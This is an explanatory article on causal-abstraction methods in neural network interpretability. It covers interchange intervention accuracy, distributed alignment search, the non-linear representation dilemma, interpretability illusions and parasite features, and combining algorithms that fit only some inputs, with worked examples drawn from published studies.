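For the base input A, A, B, C, P is true and Q is false, so the output is no. In the source input D, E, F, F, the first pair differs, so P is false. Putting the source's value of P into the base makes both variables false, which changes the algorithm's output to yes. To test whether part of a network plays the role of P, the researcher copies that part's activation from the source run into the base run and checks whether the network's output also changes to yes. With the base A, A, B, B, the same swap should change the output from yes to no, so a component that merely pushes the output toward yes would fail.

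Such a swap is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with a predicted result. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = share of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's

If the base and the source have the same value of P, the algorithm predicts no change, so a component passes even if swapping it has no effect. When half of all inputs have an equal first pair, this happens for half of random base-source pairs, and such a component scores 50%. If the score is 100%, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network for the swaps tested. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal theory. The score compares only outputs, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that it doesn't check the algorithm's variables or mechanisms directly.

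The algorithm describes a whole task, but it also provides local explanations. For example, the output for A, A, B, C is "no" because the first pair is equal and the second is not.

### Why swaps suit thresholds

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a small network that solves the equality task with weights set by hand. Code each object as 0 or 1, and let p = |a − b| and q = |c − d|. Two first-layer neurons, max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), add up to p, and two others add up to q. The final value is

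y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

The network's answer is yes if y is 0 and no if y is positive. The next table compares the actual effect of swapping the first pair's neurons to the effect that attribution patching estimates.

| p and q before | Answer before | p and q after | Answer after | Estimated change in y | True change in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | no | 1 and 1 | yes | −1.99 | −0.01 |
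| 1 and 1 | yes | 0 and 1 | no | 0 | +0.01 |

The answer flips in both rows, but the gradient estimate is 199 times too large in the first and 0 in the second. The swap is exact, like any activation patching.

The variable p has only two values. It is 0 when the objects are equal and takes the other value when they differ, so the hypothesis doesn't need to describe what the network does between the two values. Likewise, if each stable region corresponds to one value of a variable, a swap moves the activation from one region to another, however sharp the boundary is.

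### Finding the directions with gradients

A trained network rarely keeps a variable in its own set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs true only if two inputs, u and v, are both 1. Its two neurons mix the inputs:

h₁ = 0.94u − 0.34v, h₂ = 0.34u + 0.94v, output = true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), copying u from the source should make the output true. But copying h₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low for a true output. If the researcher first rotates the pair (h₁, h₂) by 20° so that one coordinate equals u, and then swaps that coordinate, the sum is 1.88 and the output is true.

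Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher chooses a layer and a number k of directions, and the search learns a matrix R whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. Each swap replaces the base activation with

h_base + R Rᵀ(h_source − h_base)

which takes the part along those directions from the source and keeps the rest. The network's own weights stay fixed.

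The search cannot follow the gradient of the accuracy, because accuracy is a step function. In the example with u and v, there are 16 pairs of base and source, and swapping h₁ already works for 15 of them. As the rotation increases from 0°, the accuracy stays at 94% until about 14° and then jumps to 100%. The search instead minimizes a smooth penalty based on the probability the network assigns to the predicted output, while the final test still counts the results of finite swaps. A low score can mean that the search got stuck, for example where the output is flat, rather than that the variable is absent.

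On the equality task, Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three layers and compared three algorithms. All three give the right output for every input, so only swaps can tell them apart. These are the accuracies for 16 neurons per layer and the largest number of directions tried:

| Intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a = b, and whether c = d | 100% | 57% | 50% |
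| Only whether a = b | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Only the identity of a | 52% | 53% | 51% |

A search restricted to groups of neurons reached only 60% for the first algorithm in layer 1. The table supports the natural algorithm, but the figures are the best of three runs and were measured on the same data used to train the rotations.

A second experiment shows why a perfect score should be interpreted carefully. The small language model BERT judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second scored 100%. But a further rotation split that variable's directions into two parts, one for the identity of each word, with 97% to 98% accuracy. The directions apparently stored the two words, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The same check on the equality network found no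 sign of the first object's identity.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended distributed alignment search to the language model Alpaca, mainly by learning the number of directions instead of fixing it in advance. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used the same method to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts such as months, and concluded that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition.

### Any network, any algorithm

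Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map between activations and variables to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
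- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The first four are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.

The equality task shows roughly why the theorem is true. Because every input has its own activation, a complicated enough map can identify the input, put the value of P in one coordinate and put everything else in the others. A swap then combines "P is false" with the remaining information about the input A, A, B, C. No real input produces this combination, so the map can translate it into any activation that makes the network output yes. If the map does this for every pair of inputs, the accuracy is 100%, whether or not the network uses P.

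Sutter and colleagues also trained small invertible neural networks as such maps. On the equality task, accuracy no longer dropped in later layers for the two algorithms that compute equalities, so the layer where a variable seems to be depends on the type of map. The most complex map still exceeded 80% accuracy on randomly initialized networks, which cannot do the task, compared with about 50% expected from a useless component.

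The results for language models were starker. The task was to choose between two names, and the algorithm's one variable was the order in which they appear. Complex maps reached 100% on randomly initialized Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The theorem's last condition fails in these cases, so the problem also occurs where the theorem doesn't apply.

The non-linear representation dilemma is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another way, but allowing every map makes success meaningless. There is no accepted rule for where to set the limit between these extremes.

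One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance during training, while the accuracy of a complex map stayed near 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Small recurrent networks are known to store sequences non-linearly, but Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in pretrained large language models that required a non-linear map.

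In their own reply, they accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, since the map does give control over the output. But they deny that every such match explains the network. A good explanation should predict what happens on inputs that weren't used to find it. For example, if a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by using P and Q, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down.

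Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this. The complex map failed when the names in the test differed from those in training, but it worked on new sentences with familiar names, even in untrained models. An ordinary held-out test is therefore too weak, and the new inputs have to differ in a way that matters to the hypothesis. It also helps to fit the same type of map to an untrained copy of the network. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2023 with rotations, and found that accuracy stayed at chance in small random networks but rose in very wide ones. They took this as reassurance that the search can't create new behavior, although the rise in wide networks is also a reason for caution.

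### Dormant pathways

Even a rotation can produce a misleading match. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 or +1 depending on the variable of interest, but later layers ignore it. The second is −0.5 for every input in the task, and the output would flip if it rose above 0. Now swap along the direction halfway between the two axes, with (−1, −0.5) as the base and (1, −0.5) as the source:

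| What the researcher swaps | Activation after the swap | Does the output flip? |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, −0.5) | No |
| Second coordinate | (−1, −0.5) | No |
| Both coordinates | (1, −0.5) | No |
| Halfway direction | (0, 0.5) | Yes |

The halfway swap passes the test by using the first coordinate, which has no effect, to move the second, which is normally dormant. It also creates an activation that no input in the task produces. Makelov, Lange and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it an interpretability illusion.

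Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that using a direction that later layers ignore is not a fault in itself. Suppose the activations are instead (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The network then stores the variable exactly along the halfway direction, even though later layers read only the second coordinate, and swapping along that direction turns the base activation into the source activation. The two sides have different cases in mind. In these examples, one can tell the cases apart by checking whether the second coordinate varies on ordinary inputs, or whether swapping the whole activation has the same effect as swapping along the halfway direction.

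Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, present both sides of this dispute and extend the original objection. In their version, one direction distinguishes the inputs and the other changes the output. Neither has to be ignored or dormant, because the fault lies in linking two directions that the network uses for unrelated purposes. They prove that an invertible linear map can link the two whenever the inputs are well enough separated along the first direction, and that a rotation can do so under stricter conditions.

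They demonstrated this with an algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, so that "The woman next to the counter" continues with "are". No competent model of English follows this rule. Yet in a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they found a map under which swaps made the verb follow the subject's gender. The map was a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

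The first algorithm is far-fetched, but the second example uses a more plausible one. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, the ones digits add up to 11, so the hypothesized algorithm carries a one and outputs 91. Copying the carry variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the output to 81. The variable came from a published benchmark, and rotations had failed to find it, but the slightly more flexible map did.

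Sutter and colleagues then removed the two directions that the map used. The model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it barely needed them. Models can compensate for a missing part, so this check alone is inconclusive. But the direction that distinguished carries was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, and a similar map could use it to change sums by amounts other than 10, which a carry would never do. In a genuine case, where a singular or plural subject determines the verb, the two directions lined up. Together these checks are good evidence that the match was spurious, but they don't rule out a carry variable, since Llama could store one non-linearly.

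*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), published a few months earlier, takes high interchange intervention accuracy to mean that a network faithfully implements the hypothesis. The carry example shows that this inference needs further support, such as tests that remove the directions or map how the output changes around them.

### Algorithms that fit only some inputs

Scores between chance and 100% are common and hard to interpret. An accuracy of 70% could come from an algorithm that describes the model correctly on most inputs or from one that is misleading about all of them. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, address this by using different algorithms for different inputs.

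In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 (1,000 possible inputs). One candidate algorithm first computes X + Y. If the model uses it, then with 2 + 3 + 4 as the base and 5 + 1 + 6 as the source, replacing the base's partial sum with the source's should give 6 + 4 = 10. Other candidates add a different pair first or keep a number separate. In the first four layers, the swap results were consistent with the model keeping the numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the total remained. In the layers between, every informative algorithm was only partly accurate.

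For each algorithm, Pîslar and colleagues recorded which pairs of inputs gave the predicted outputs when swapped in both directions. They then assigned as many inputs as possible to each algorithm while keeping its accuracy above a chosen threshold. They assigned the remaining inputs to a trivial algorithm, which is always accurate but explains nothing because it has no informative intermediate step. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to the non-trivial algorithms.

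When the accuracy threshold was high, a combination of algorithms covered more inputs than any of them did alone. In a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs at 100% accuracy, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. At a threshold of 80%, combining made no difference because single algorithms already covered every input. The high figures should be read with some caution, because choosing inputs after seeing which swaps succeed raises accuracy even if some of the successes are luck.

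Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) address that weakness in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They also look for groups of inputs on which nearly all swaps work, but then train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs to the group. One test used Gemma-2-2B and prompts that list ten short facts, such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model stores the position of the relevant fact and uses it to find the answer. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs, and most of these involved the first three facts or the last one. A rule based on position alone classified new prompts with 90% accuracy, and a classifier that used the model's sparse features reached 98%.

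The failures can also suggest a better algorithm. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃" and found an early activation that matched the final output with only 78% accuracy. On most inputs where it matched, "o₁ and o₂" was false, so the output equaled o₃. The activation therefore held o₃ and not the output. Repeating the procedure recovered the whole formula and ruled out "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)", which gives the same outputs through different intermediate steps.

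High accuracy within a group can be uninformative, however. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model they tested, Li and colleagues looked for directions that store the language spoken in a city. Overall accuracy was 14.3%, but it was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. The hypothesis predicts that swaps between cities that share a language will change nothing, so even directions with no effect would pass. Most swaps between cities with different languages, which were the informative ones, failed. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the directions don't represent language in general.
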